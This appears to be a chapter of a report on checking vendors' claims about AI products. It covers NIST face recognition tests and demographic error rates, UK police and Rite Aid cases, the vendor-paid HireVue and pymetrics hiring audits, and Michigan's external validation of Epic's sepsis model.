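IBM's response to the first audit shows how much a confidence threshold can change an error rate. IBM reported from its own version of the test that its new product mislabelled 3.5% of darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident, while the researchers had counted every answer. In the 2017 test, IBM's software had been least confident about darker-skinned women, so this threshold would probably exclude more of them than of any other group. A buyer shown the lower figure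 needs to know how many faces the vendor left out.

### How NIST tests face recognition

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, directly tests how well algorithms match identities. Developers who choose to take part submit their algorithms free of charge, and NIST runs them on large collections of photographs that the developers never see. It treats each algorithm as a black box and publishes the results under the developer's name. Amazon's Rekognition was not in these tests in 2019 because, according to Amazon, it ran only on the company's own cloud and NIST could not download it.

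A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called a template, and reports a match if the similarity score between two templates is above a threshold. A false match (false positive) links photographs of two different people, and a false non-match (false negative) fails to link two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

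One-to-one matching compares two photographs, as when a phone unlocks or a border gate checks a traveller against a passport. One-to-many matching compares one photograph with every face in a database or watchlist and returns the likely candidates. Patrick Grother, who works on the tests at NIST, has pointed out that a false negative on a phone means trying again, whereas a false positive in a one-to-many search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition errors, as of March 2026. Police held one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking. She was eight months pregnant, and video showed that the suspect was not.

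*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST's first large study of differences between demographic groups, tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. False positive rates varied between groups much more than false negative rates did. In one-to-one matching, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The concern that the audits had raised about identity matching was therefore justified, although NIST had to measure identity matching separately to show this.

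The Security Industry Association points out in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that the NIST study named six suppliers of one-to-many algorithms whose false positive rates showed no detectable difference between groups. The association represents companies that sell this technology, but the finding is NIST's own. A buyer's choice of algorithm therefore matters a great deal.

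NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, with tables from March 2025, now lists how error rates differ between demographic groups for each one-to-one algorithm. NIST sets a threshold at which about 1 in 33,000 comparisons overall (0.00003) produce a false match. It then compares pairs of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, and reports the ratio of the worst group's false match rate to the best group's. False negatives depend heavily on lighting and camera angle, so better photography can reduce them. False positives differ between groups even in excellent photographs, and one possible cause is that the training images included too few people from some groups.

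*Face Recognition*, a set of slides from June (Grother, 2026), gives an example of one algorithm's errors on men aged 20 to 35. At the same threshold, the algorithm falsely matched two different men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two different men born in Ghana about once in 1,550.

These rates grow quickly in a one-to-many search. If each comparison has a chance *f* of a false match, and the system treats a search of *N* faces as *N* separate comparisons, the chance of at least one false match is

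1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

Suppose a watchlist holds 1,000 young men, all from the same country as the man in front of the camera, who is not on the list. By Grother's figures, the chance of a false match is about 4% for a man born in Poland and 48% for a man born in Ghana. Real watchlists are more mixed, and an owner would normally set a stricter threshold for searching. NIST also warns that some one-to-many algorithms do not work this way, so they need separate tests.

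Overall accuracy has improved a great deal. In a demonstration from the same slides, Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched it with 10 algorithms. They could find him from photographs taken many years later, or even in full profile. He says a face search will now succeed "100% of the time" if, among other conditions, the algorithm is recent and one of the leaders, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, and the new one is of reasonable quality. He lists twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks and demographic differences as exceptions.

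### Why a NIST score does not certify a product

Vendors advertise their NIST rankings. In August 2026, ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026) relayed the French company's announcement that it had come first in every mugshot search scenario, including one with 12 million identities. These results are useful evidence about the algorithm IDEMIA submitted. But Grother states in his slides that the benchmarks are neither certification nor procurement advice, and several of his examples show why.

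A buyer running old software learns little from its vendor's latest ranking, because performance can differ between versions. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly, while two from 2014 failed, including one from NEC, a major vendor.

Accuracy also depends on the camera. NIST measures false matches on high-quality frontal portraits. Grother shows that very low-resolution images can get high similarity scores with the wrong person, and that faces turned away from the camera raise both kinds of error. A shop's ceiling camera produces many such images.

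The system's owner also sets the threshold and decides who goes on the watchlist. Even an accurate system can give mostly wrong alerts if few people it scans are on the list, for the same reason that base rates mattered with COMPAS. Suppose a camera scans 100,000 people, 10 of whom are on a watchlist, and the system spots 9 of the 10 but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will produce about 100 false alerts and 9 true ones, so 92% of its alerts will be wrong. Buolamwini's testimony cites a figure from the campaign group Big Brother Watch that 91% of alerts were wrong for police in South Wales in 2017 and 2018.

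Police forces in London and South Wales made the same distinction between an algorithm and a system in use. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), they already knew from NIST's tests that their algorithm performed well. They still tested it with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, to learn how it performed in operational conditions.

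A vendor's record with other customers is no substitute either. Buolamwini's testimony describes a Brooklyn landlord who planned to install a face recognition entry system from StoneLock. The company told tenants that 40% of Fortune 100 firms had used its technology. But more than 90% of the tenants were people of colour, and some were children or elderly, so office workers' experience was weak evidence of how well the system would work for them. According to the tenants' legal filing, the landlord had not asked for accuracy figures by group.

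### Rite Aid and IntelliVision

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The Federation of American Scientists reports that staff acting on wrong matches confronted customers, banned some from stores and searched an 11-year-old girl. False positive rates were higher in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. The FTC brought a case against the company in December 2023, and the resulting order banned it from using face recognition in its stores for five years.

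The FTC acted against the buyer, Rite Aid, rather than the companies that supplied the software. It alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the technology's accuracy before using it, and had not asked its vendors whether they had. It also alleged that the company used poor-quality images and had no procedure for tracking how often matches were wrong. Rite Aid would not have needed the source code to avoid these alleged failures. Its staff saw the people the system flagged and could have recorded each mistake by store.

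A year later, the FTC announced an action against a vendor, IntelliVision, over its claim of zero bias. The FTC cited NIST's test results for algorithms that IntelliVision had submitted, alleging that none was among the hundred best for error rates across groups defined by traits such as region of birth and sex.

NIST's results were public, so IntelliVision's customers could have looked them up too. A benchmark can contradict a claim as broad as "zero bias", even though it cannot establish that a product will work fairly on a customer's doorstep. If an algorithm's false match rate differs severalfold between groups on high-quality portraits, using a home camera is unlikely to remove the difference.

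### The UK police database

British police forces can compare a photograph of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The NPL tested this search tool too, and its findings became public in December 2025. It measured the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for a person who is not in the database that still return a candidate. Press reports collected by the AI Incident Database give its results at a lower setting of the tool:

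| Group | False positive identification rate | Wrong results per 10,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian people | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black people | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

The rate for Black people as a whole was more than 100 times the rate for white people, and the rate for Black women was about 25 times the rate for Black men. As in *Gender Shades*, a breakdown by race alone would not have shown how badly the tool did for Black women.

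These rates apply to a particular threshold setting. At a low threshold, the tool returns weaker resemblances, which include more wrong people. The NPL found a similar pattern in its earlier test of the live system that London's Metropolitan Police uses to scan crowds. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that false positives rose at the lower thresholds, 0.58 and 0.56, where a statistically significant imbalance between ethnic groups also began to appear. The same software can therefore pass or fail a fairness test depending on the threshold the police choose.

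Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Investigators may think a longer list of candidates is worth some wrong names, since an officer still reviews it. But this harms the people wrongly listed, who were disproportionately Black and Asian at the more permissive setting. The police had an independent test, which most buyers lack, but the test alone did not determine their choice.

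The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with police bodies and the Home Office, the government department responsible for policing. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, said that forces appeared to have deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards", but acknowledged that they had since introduced mitigations.

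The Home Office said it had since bought a new algorithm, which it had tested and found to have "no statistically significant" bias, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. That may be a large improvement, but how much the result shows depends on the threshold and the number of people in the test. If the true false positive rate for a group were 1%, a test with 200 searches for people in that group would still have a 13% chance of finding no false positives.

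## Two vendor-paid audits of hiring software, HireVue and pymetrics

Outsiders could test face recognition because several vendors sold it to anyone who opened an account. Vendors of hiring software sell to employers, and applicants see at most their own results. In 2020 two American vendors paid outsiders to audit their software. HireVue, which records and scores video interviews, hired a consultancy. pymetrics, which screens applicants with computer games, funded a team from Northeastern University. Both vendors passed, but the consultancy worked mainly from documents and interviews, while the university team read the source code.

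### HireVue before the audit

Employers that use HireVue have job applicants record answers to set questions on a webcam. The employer's staff can watch the recording, or HireVue's software can score it. Maurer (2021) reports that HireVue had more than 700 customers, and *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021) reports that about 20% of them used the automatic scoring.

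HireVue's software used to take facial movements into account. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit group, complained to the FTC about this, arguing that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias (EPIC, 2021). That same year, according to VentureBeat, a HireVue executive said that facial analysis could account for 10% to 30% of a competency score. Lindsey Zuloaga, the company's chief data scientist, later told Kahn that nonverbal data usually added about 0.25% to a model's predictive power, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. If both statements are right, facial analysis could change an applicant's score considerably while usually adding very little predictive power.

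Maurer reports that HireVue dropped facial analysis in March 2020, a month before its audit began. ORCAA, the auditor, wrote that older models kept facial analysis until their annual review. HireVue announced the change and the audit's results together in January 2021, so a reader could easily credit the auditor with a decision HireVue had already made.

### What ORCAA examined

O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who wrote a well-known book criticising algorithmic decisions, audited HireVue in April and May 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of one product, a ready-made assessment for students and others early in their careers. The software scored recorded answers and games on eight competencies, such as communication and adaptability, and ranked the applicants. The top applicants went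 on to an in-person interview, the bottom ones were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest.

ORCAA first defined the use case and read HireVue's documents. It then interviewed HireVue's data scientists, psychologists and lawyers, as well as one customer, a fairness researcher, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It asked them how the tool could fail and what a failure would mean for them. ORCAA put the answers into an "ethical matrix", a grid of the people affected and their concerns. ORCAA and HireVue used the matrix to identify the concerns that could make the product unacceptable to someone, then listed steps to investigate or fix each one.

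HireVue did the statistical testing itself. The company calculates impact ratios by sex, race, ethnicity and age, and tests whether chance could explain the gaps. It does not release an assessment if a gap is large and statistically significant. If the evidence is partial or inconclusive, HireVue recommends that the employer not use the assessment to reject people. A buyer should ask whether its assessment came with that recommendation. ORCAA concluded that the procedure met the main legal standard but published no pass rates, so readers cannot check the ratios.

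ORCAA also found that the software accurately predicted the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. This doesn't show that the scores predict job performance, because the reviewers could be wrong. The audit left out HireVue's custom assessments, which predict an outcome chosen by the client, such as sales or length of service. In Brookings' view, the audit missed the types of model most likely to produce biased results. ORCAA also took HireVue's word for which remedies the company had carried out.

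### The short answers

About 5% of videos were inaudible, very short or otherwise unusable, and HireVue set them aside for a human to score. The audit's most concrete discovery, from an analysis it prompted, was that this rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know".

HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers for the software to score them accurately, then let it do so. This closed the gap in how often the system set applicants aside for human review, but ORCAA does not report how the software scored the applicants it would previously have set aside. If it gives low scores to answers like "I don't know", this change may have replaced human review with automatic rejection.

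The four-fifths rule might not catch such an effect. Suppose 8% of one group's applicants give very short answers, and human reviewers would pass half of them. If the software passes none, the group's pass rate falls by four percentage points, for example from 50% to 46%. If another group still passes at 50%, the impact ratio is 0.92, above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

### How the audit became marketing

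ORCAA wrote that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", meaning the ready-made assessments it had examined. In its press release, HireVue (2021) replaced "the" with its own name in brackets, which made the sentence seem to cover HireVue's assessments in general. On the same day, Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*, put the company's name inside the quotation without brackets.

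HireVue and Zuloaga both called the audited case "representative", but ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to choose a difficult case because such cases teach more. The press release did mention early-career hiring, so a careful reader could see that the audit was limited. But VentureBeat reports that reading the eight-page report required signing a legal agreement.

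Alex Engler of Brookings wrote that HireVue was more interested in "favorable press than legitimate introspection". Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors AI systems for bias, told The Markup in *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* that HireVue had undermined the whole field by turning a thoughtful analysis into marketing. Critics also objected that ORCAA had not examined the code or the training data.

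HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied misrepresenting the results. Zuloaga told The Markup that HireVue had been open to any kind of audit and ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use case. She also told HR Brew that HireVue had not limited ORCAA's access and had given ORCAA every analysis it asked for (*What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?*, 2022). O'Neil said she could not comment, so the public has only the vendor's account of what the auditor could have seen.

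If that account is accurate, HireVue did not hide its code from ORCAA. But the account does not justify the word "representative", which ORCAA's caveat contradicts. Zuloaga said the audited case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take, but gave no figures.

Others were more sympathetic. Kahn conceded that damage control might have been part of the motive but called the audit an example for other businesses to follow. Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, told VentureBeat that complaints about how HireVue released the results showed the need for legal standards.

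### HireVue after the audit

HireVue later commissioned more audits. In April 2021, it published one by Landers Workforce Science on its use of industrial psychology, the field that covers whether hiring tests measure what a job requires. HireVue's announcement quoted the audit as finding "no weaknesses that critically undermine HireVue's approach". In January 2023, HireVue hired DCI Consulting to test its algorithms by race, sex and combinations of the two, the kind of audit New York City's bias-audit law requires.

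The ORCAA report had noted that HireVue compared native with non-native English speakers but had not yet studied regional accents. HireVue also had little data on disability, because employers often do not collect it. A later complaint concerns both accent and disability.

The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) concerns D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman who worked for the software company Intuit during tax seasons from late 2019 and received a bonus every year. In 2024 she applied for promotion, and Intuit required a HireVue interview. According to the complaint, some spoken content had no subtitles, and Intuit did not provide the human captioner she had asked for. She did not get the job and was advised in feedback to "practice active listening". HR Dive reports that the ACLU of Colorado filed the complaint in March 2025 with the state's civil rights agency and the EEOC.

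The allegations remain unproven. The ACLU argues that HireVue's speech recognition probably mistranscribed D.K.'s answers before the software scored them. It cites a study of several other systems, which on average got half the words wrong when deaf and hard-of-hearing people spoke. The study makes an error plausible but doesn't show how well HireVue's system transcribed her.

If D.K.'s account is correct, Intuit already had evidence that software could misinterpret her speech. One of its own programs had done so, wrongly marking her down for departing from call scripts, and the company had moved her from phone calls to text chat. She had also told the chair of Intuit's accessibility team about her concerns with HireVue in 2023. Impact ratios by race and sex would not have revealed the problem, since they don't compare deaf applicants with hearing ones.

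### How pymetrics builds a model

pymetrics builds a separate model for each job a client wants to fill. Wilson and colleagues explain that it starts with 50 to 100 of the client's strong performers, who play a set of 12 games that yield 64 measurements of how each person plays. pymetrics then draws a comparison group from its database of past players, chosen to resemble the likely applicants. A machine-learning program learns to tell the strong performers from the comparison group.

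Pymetrics uses a third group, usually of more than 10,000 past players, to test the model for adverse impact. These players have volunteered their sex and ethnicity, and pymetrics balances the numbers from each category. The model sorts people into "highly recommended", "recommended" and "not recommended", typically with cut-offs at the 70th and 50th percentiles. To pass, the model must have an impact ratio of at least 0.8 at both cut-offs.

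If 54% of men and 46% of women score above the 50th percentile, the ratio is 0.85, which is high enough. But the model still fails if 34% of men and 26% of women score above the 70th percentile, because the ratio there is 0.76. The software searches for a combination of game measurements that predicts well and meets the rule. If it finds none, pymetrics works with the client to choose the strong performers differently, or abandons the model.

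### The Northeastern audit's five questions

The Northeastern team examined this process in the summer of 2020. pymetrics gave the auditors eight notebooks, which are files that combine code with its results and the data scientist's notes. One was a blank template. pymetrics picked five at random from client projects of the previous six months and added one from a client that had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. The last notebook came with the data pymetrics had used to build and test the model, and the auditors spent most of their time on it.

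The auditors first checked whether the code applied the four-fifths rule as pymetrics' documents described. They read the code and found that it calculated the ratios correctly for two sexes and five racial or ethnic categories. The completed notebooks used consistent code, except for the notebook for the client with special requests.

The code also showed that the models did not discriminate directly by using race or sex as an input, and that they did not use obvious substitutes such as postal codes. pymetrics used demographic data only to test models and to choose which game measurements to include, so race and sex still influenced which model it selected.

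Next, the auditors tried to get a biased model past the test. They imagined a dishonest client who could tamper with the sample of strong performers, perhaps by submitting only white men or by having one employee play 50 times under different names. They built samples skewed towards groups such as white men and ran them through the system. Sometimes the software could not produce a model that met the rule, and the process stopped. In other cases it produced a compliant model despite the skewed sample. The auditors found no way to bypass the test in the notebook.

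On the fourth question, a person could still get around the bias test. The software did not stop a data scientist from uploading a model without running the test, and the live system did not repeat it. pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions, into which the data scientist copied key figures by hand, and on a second data scientist who reviewed the work. The auditors judged this a reasonable safeguard, since releasing a biased model on purpose would take two people. This is weaker evidence than the code, because a checklist works only if people complete it honestly and the reviewer reads it.

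The last question was whether the way pymetrics prepared its data could hide bias. Players sometimes skip a game or lose their connection, and pymetrics filled the gaps with the median value for all players. In the test group, 2,666 of 10,786 people were missing at least one value, and Black players tended to be missing more. Filling gaps with the median can make groups look more alike than they are, so a model might pass the test when it should fail.

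*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the auditors' own report by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, describes how they tested the effect of filling in missing data. They took the 8,120 players with complete data, deleted between 10% and 50% of the values at random, and tried seven ways of filling the gaps. Using the median was the least accurate. They then filled in the test data with the better methods and retested the model that pymetrics had chosen. It still met the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile. That range includes pymetrics' usual cut-offs, but not the cut-off for an employer that interviews only the top 10%.

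### The contract and its safeguards

Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits* page includes its contract with pymetrics, the budget, the auditors' report and an agreement that barred the lead auditor, Christo Wilson, from working for pymetrics' competitors. Under the contract, pymetrics paid the university $104,465 in three instalments. Wilson and colleagues say all the money arrived before they delivered their findings. The contract made that order likely but did not guarantee it, because the last payment was due within 30 days of the project's end and the report within 60.

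The university also says, mostly correctly, that pymetrics did not know in advance which tests the auditors would run. However, the contract mentions experiments with training data made up of "100% white men", so pymetrics knew about one kind of test. The auditors did not disclose the rest of their methods, even when they needed the company's technical help.

pymetrics had 30 days to see a planned publication and start repairs before the public learned of a problem. It could have those repairs recorded in the publication, but could not edit the findings or block them. The university kept full editorial control, except that pymetrics could have proprietary information removed. The public version of the auditors' report lacks the section on model training for this reason, though the academic paper includes a simplified account.

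The contract also limited how pymetrics could advertise the audit. The company could use the university's name in an initial press release about the project's existence and purpose. It could share the final report only whole and unedited, and it could state facts about its relationship with the university as long as it described the relationship accurately. An auditor might want such terms because of press releases like HireVue's.

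Four pymetrics employees are among the co-authors of the academic paper, which states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results. But the paper and the auditors' own report describe one result differently. The paper states that the auditors found no alternative that outperformed the original model on fairness or prediction. In their own report, the auditors described one retrained model that had similar impact ratios to the original and recognised slightly more of the strong performers (77% instead of 75%), and another that was fairer at the 80th percentile but recognised fewer of them (68%). The differences between the models are small, and the auditors warned that they might not hold for other data. Buyers who want the detail will find it in the auditors' report.

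### What the pymetrics audit left out

Before the pymetrics audit started, the auditors agreed not to question the four-fifths rule as the measure of fairness. The audit confirmed that pymetrics met this rule, which Frida Polli, the company's chief executive, had told Fortune (2019) should be a "minimum standard for avoiding bias".

The auditors also agreed not to test combined groups, such as Black women, although separate ratios for sex and race can hide gaps between these groups. pymetrics had shown interest in the question, but according to the joint paper, the parties left it out because choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators do not set could expose the company to legal disputes.

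The audit also did not cover whether the games predict job performance. Wilson told HR Brew that he did not feel qualified to judge this because he is not a cognitive scientist. Polli said that a validation study was under review for publication. *A Silicon Valley Love Triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2021) proposes auditing hiring tools to bring out the assumptions used to justify them. For pymetrics, the main assumption is that applicants who play like a client's best employees will do the job well.

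Pymetrics's training method gives a reason to question that assumption. The comparison group consists of past players from the database, not the client's weaker employees. A model could therefore separate the client's best employees from the comparison group by picking up habits common to everyone at the company, such as those of people with similar schooling, without identifying what makes the best employees good. The model that the auditors examined most closely had an AUC of 0.72, which shows that it could tell the groups apart fairly well but doesn't explain why.

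The auditors also did not examine the checks that pymetrics says it runs on models after launch. These checks matter because the test group consists of past players, who may differ from the people who apply for a particular job. The group also includes only players who chose to answer an optional survey on sex and ethnicity. pymetrics says more than 75% of players complete the survey, and it gave the auditors an internal study suggesting the rate was similar across groups. The auditors found this somewhat reassuring but could not settle the matter.

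Finally, the auditors assumed that pymetrics had given them genuine and typical materials. They had seven completed notebooks, while pymetrics had more than 600 active client projects between January and October 2020. The company drew the random sample of five. If one project in five had departed from the standard process, even an honestly drawn sample of that size would have missed all of those projects about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

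The auditors watched a pymetrics data scientist build, test and launch a model, and the process matched the notebooks. But they can't re-examine the data, because the contract required them to delete it within 24 hours of the project's end and barred them from using it even to continue the same research.

### Comparing the auditors' independence

| | HireVue and ORCAA | pymetrics and Northeastern |
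|---|---|---|
| Who selected the auditor? | HireVue | pymetrics |
| Who paid? | HireVue paid the consultancy | pymetrics paid the university |
| Who set the scope? | ORCAA asked for one challenging use case, and HireVue chose it | Both parties, in a published contract |
| What could the auditor examine? | Documents, interviews and HireVue's own analyses | Source code, notebooks, one project's data and a live demonstration |
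| Who could publish? | HireVue released the report to readers who signed an agreement | The university, after 30 days' notice and without proprietary details |

HireVue and pymetrics each chose and paid their own auditor. Ryan Carrier, who heads ForHumanity, a group that promotes independent AI audits, told HR Brew that neither project was really an audit and called such work "a consulting gig". He thinks "audit" should mean work by certified practitioners who follow independent standards and do not feed their results back to the company.

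Brookings points out that the less thorough audit came from a firm that depends on auditing fees, and the more thorough one from academics with other income. Two cases can't show that income explains the difference in thoroughness, because the teams also had different skills and methods. Experiments that vary who pays the auditor provide better evidence of whether payment affects audits.

The difference in access may partly reflect what the auditors asked for. According to Zuloaga, ORCAA could have seen more but chose to focus on how the tool affected people. A vendor could therefore truthfully say its auditor had "full access" even if the auditor never looked at the code, so the buyer needs to know what the auditor examined.

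### Whether a vendor can choose its own exam

A vendor can limit a cooperative audit to questions it expects to answer well. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that their audit succeeded in large part because pymetrics had already documented practices that an outsider could check. A vendor without such practices has little reason to volunteer. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often loses work because companies' lawyers fear she will find a problem they can't fix and can no longer deny knowing about. Published audits are therefore likely to come from vendors that expected to pass, so even many good results are weak evidence about vendors that never asked for an audit.

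The main reply is that auditors with access to the code can answer questions that nobody outside could. A researcher who played pymetrics' games a thousand times under invented names would not learn whether the company tests every model before launch, or that the live system accepted models without repeating the bias test. The auditors found that weakness within the agreed scope and published it, although it was unflattering to pymetrics.

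The reply is convincing for claims about procedure. pymetrics said it applied the four-fifths rule before launch, and the audit is good evidence that its standard process did so in 2020. The audit's narrow scope does not make that finding wrong, but a narrow finding becomes misleading when a vendor uses it to support a broader claim, as HireVue did by calling its audited case representative.

Pymetrics still gained an advantage by choosing the questions, because the audit did not test whether the people the tool recommends do the job better, which is what an employer would care about most. Testing that requires records of how people performed after the employer hired them, ideally including some whom the tool had not recommended, and reading more code could not replace those records. The employer is better placed than any outside auditor to collect them, and it can also compare pass rates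 among its own applicants.

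## A hospital tests a vendor's sepsis alarm on its own patients

A hospital can check a medical prediction more easily than most employers can check a hiring score, because its records eventually show whether the patient developed the illness. Researchers at the University of Michigan checked an alarm for sepsis, a condition in which a severe inflammatory response to an infection damages the organs. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), sepsis accounts for a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and clinicians often miss them.

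### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic records software, which 56% of American hospitals and health systems used in 2021. The software included a sepsis model, so hospitals could adopt the model easily. The first version, released in 2018, used a weighted formula to turn a patient's vital signs, test results, medications and other data into a score from 0 to 100. It updated the score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerted staff when the score reached a threshold the hospital had chosen.

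Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and told customers that its AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83. (An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used the model by 2021.

Karandeep Singh, a physician at the University of Michigan, chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning in its health system. The health system had licensed Epic's sepsis model, but nobody had independently validated it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

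### Michigan's results

Singh and colleagues compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis from signs of infection and failing organs in the patient's record, using criteria close to those of US health agencies. In their 2021 study, the model had an AUC of 0.63.

At Michigan's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model's sensitivity was 33%, meaning that it flagged a third of the patients who developed sepsis. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays. In a typical 1,000 stays, that works out as follows:

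- About 66 patients developed sepsis. The model flagged 22 of them and missed 44.
- The model also flagged about 159 patients who did not develop sepsis.

Staff had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If they instead responded every time a score crossed the threshold, they would need 109 evaluations to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation.

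Many of the correct alerts added little because clinicians had already acted. Of the 22 sepsis patients flagged per 1,000 stays, about 17 received timely antibiotics anyway (no later than three hours after onset). The alarm could have sped up treatment for the other five. About 18 more patients per 1,000 stays got neither an alert nor timely antibiotics.

### Why Epic's figure was higher

In an interview with Malcom for *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the gap in accuracy to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary between hospitals and departments. It had also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they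 recognised it, but a hospital buys an alarm mainly for the cases its clinicians would otherwise recognise late or miss.

The timing of the scores matters too. A patient's score may rise after a doctor orders antibiotics, because the first version of the model used antibiotics as an input. An evaluation that includes such late scores gives the model credit for repeating the doctor's suspicion. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in 77,582 stays at Michigan by gradually excluding later scores:

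| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs that clinicians suspected sepsis were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Before they ordered any of these, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. Some decline is expected because less is known about a patient early in a stay, but the model performed worst when a warning would have been most useful. A vendor could truthfully report an AUC of 0.87 for the same model and patients, so a buyer needs to know which scores the vendor counted.

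Michigan was not one of the three sites where Epic developed the model, and patients at those sites may have been easier to assess. A later study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). The model also did badly in two county emergency departments in Texas, where *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes.

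### Epic's reply

Epic said the Michigan researchers had used a "hypothetical" set-up without the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It argued that their low threshold suited a rapid response team willing to check many patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms.

But Michigan Medicine had itself adopted the threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. At a higher threshold, the model would have missed more than the 67% of sepsis patients it already missed. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds.

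Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic also pointed out the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might have missed. These are the five patients per 1,000 mentioned above. Because sepsis is so deadly, 183 earlier warnings could be valuable, but the model flagged 6,971 stays to produce them, or about 38 stays per patient.

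The company also rejected the charge of secrecy, saying that customers' administrators could see the full formula and its inputs. Hospitals may therefore have had better access than most buyers of AI tools. They could have seen from the formula that the model used antibiotics as an input, but they still had to compare its scores with their own patients' outcomes to learn how often it was wrong.

The best counter-evidence Epic cited was a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. An alarm with a mediocre AUC could still save lives if it prompted staff to look again at the right patients. However, studies that compare death rates before and after a hospital introduces an alarm are hard to interpret, because staff who are newly alert to sepsis may diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death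 rate even if no additional patient survives.

### The redesigned model

Epic released a second version in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that the company began recommending training the model on each hospital's own data before clinical use. Epic also adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders. These changes address the main weaknesses that outside researchers had identified.

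*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reported the first large test across several health systems. Wong had also led the 2021 study, so the team had no obvious reason to favor Epic. The four systems, including Michigan, had trained the new version on their own data. Across 227,091 patient encounters, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time the test supported its claim.

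The new version also remained useful before clinicians suspected sepsis, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.90. A fairness check found no major differences in accuracy by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those associated with each group's sepsis rate.

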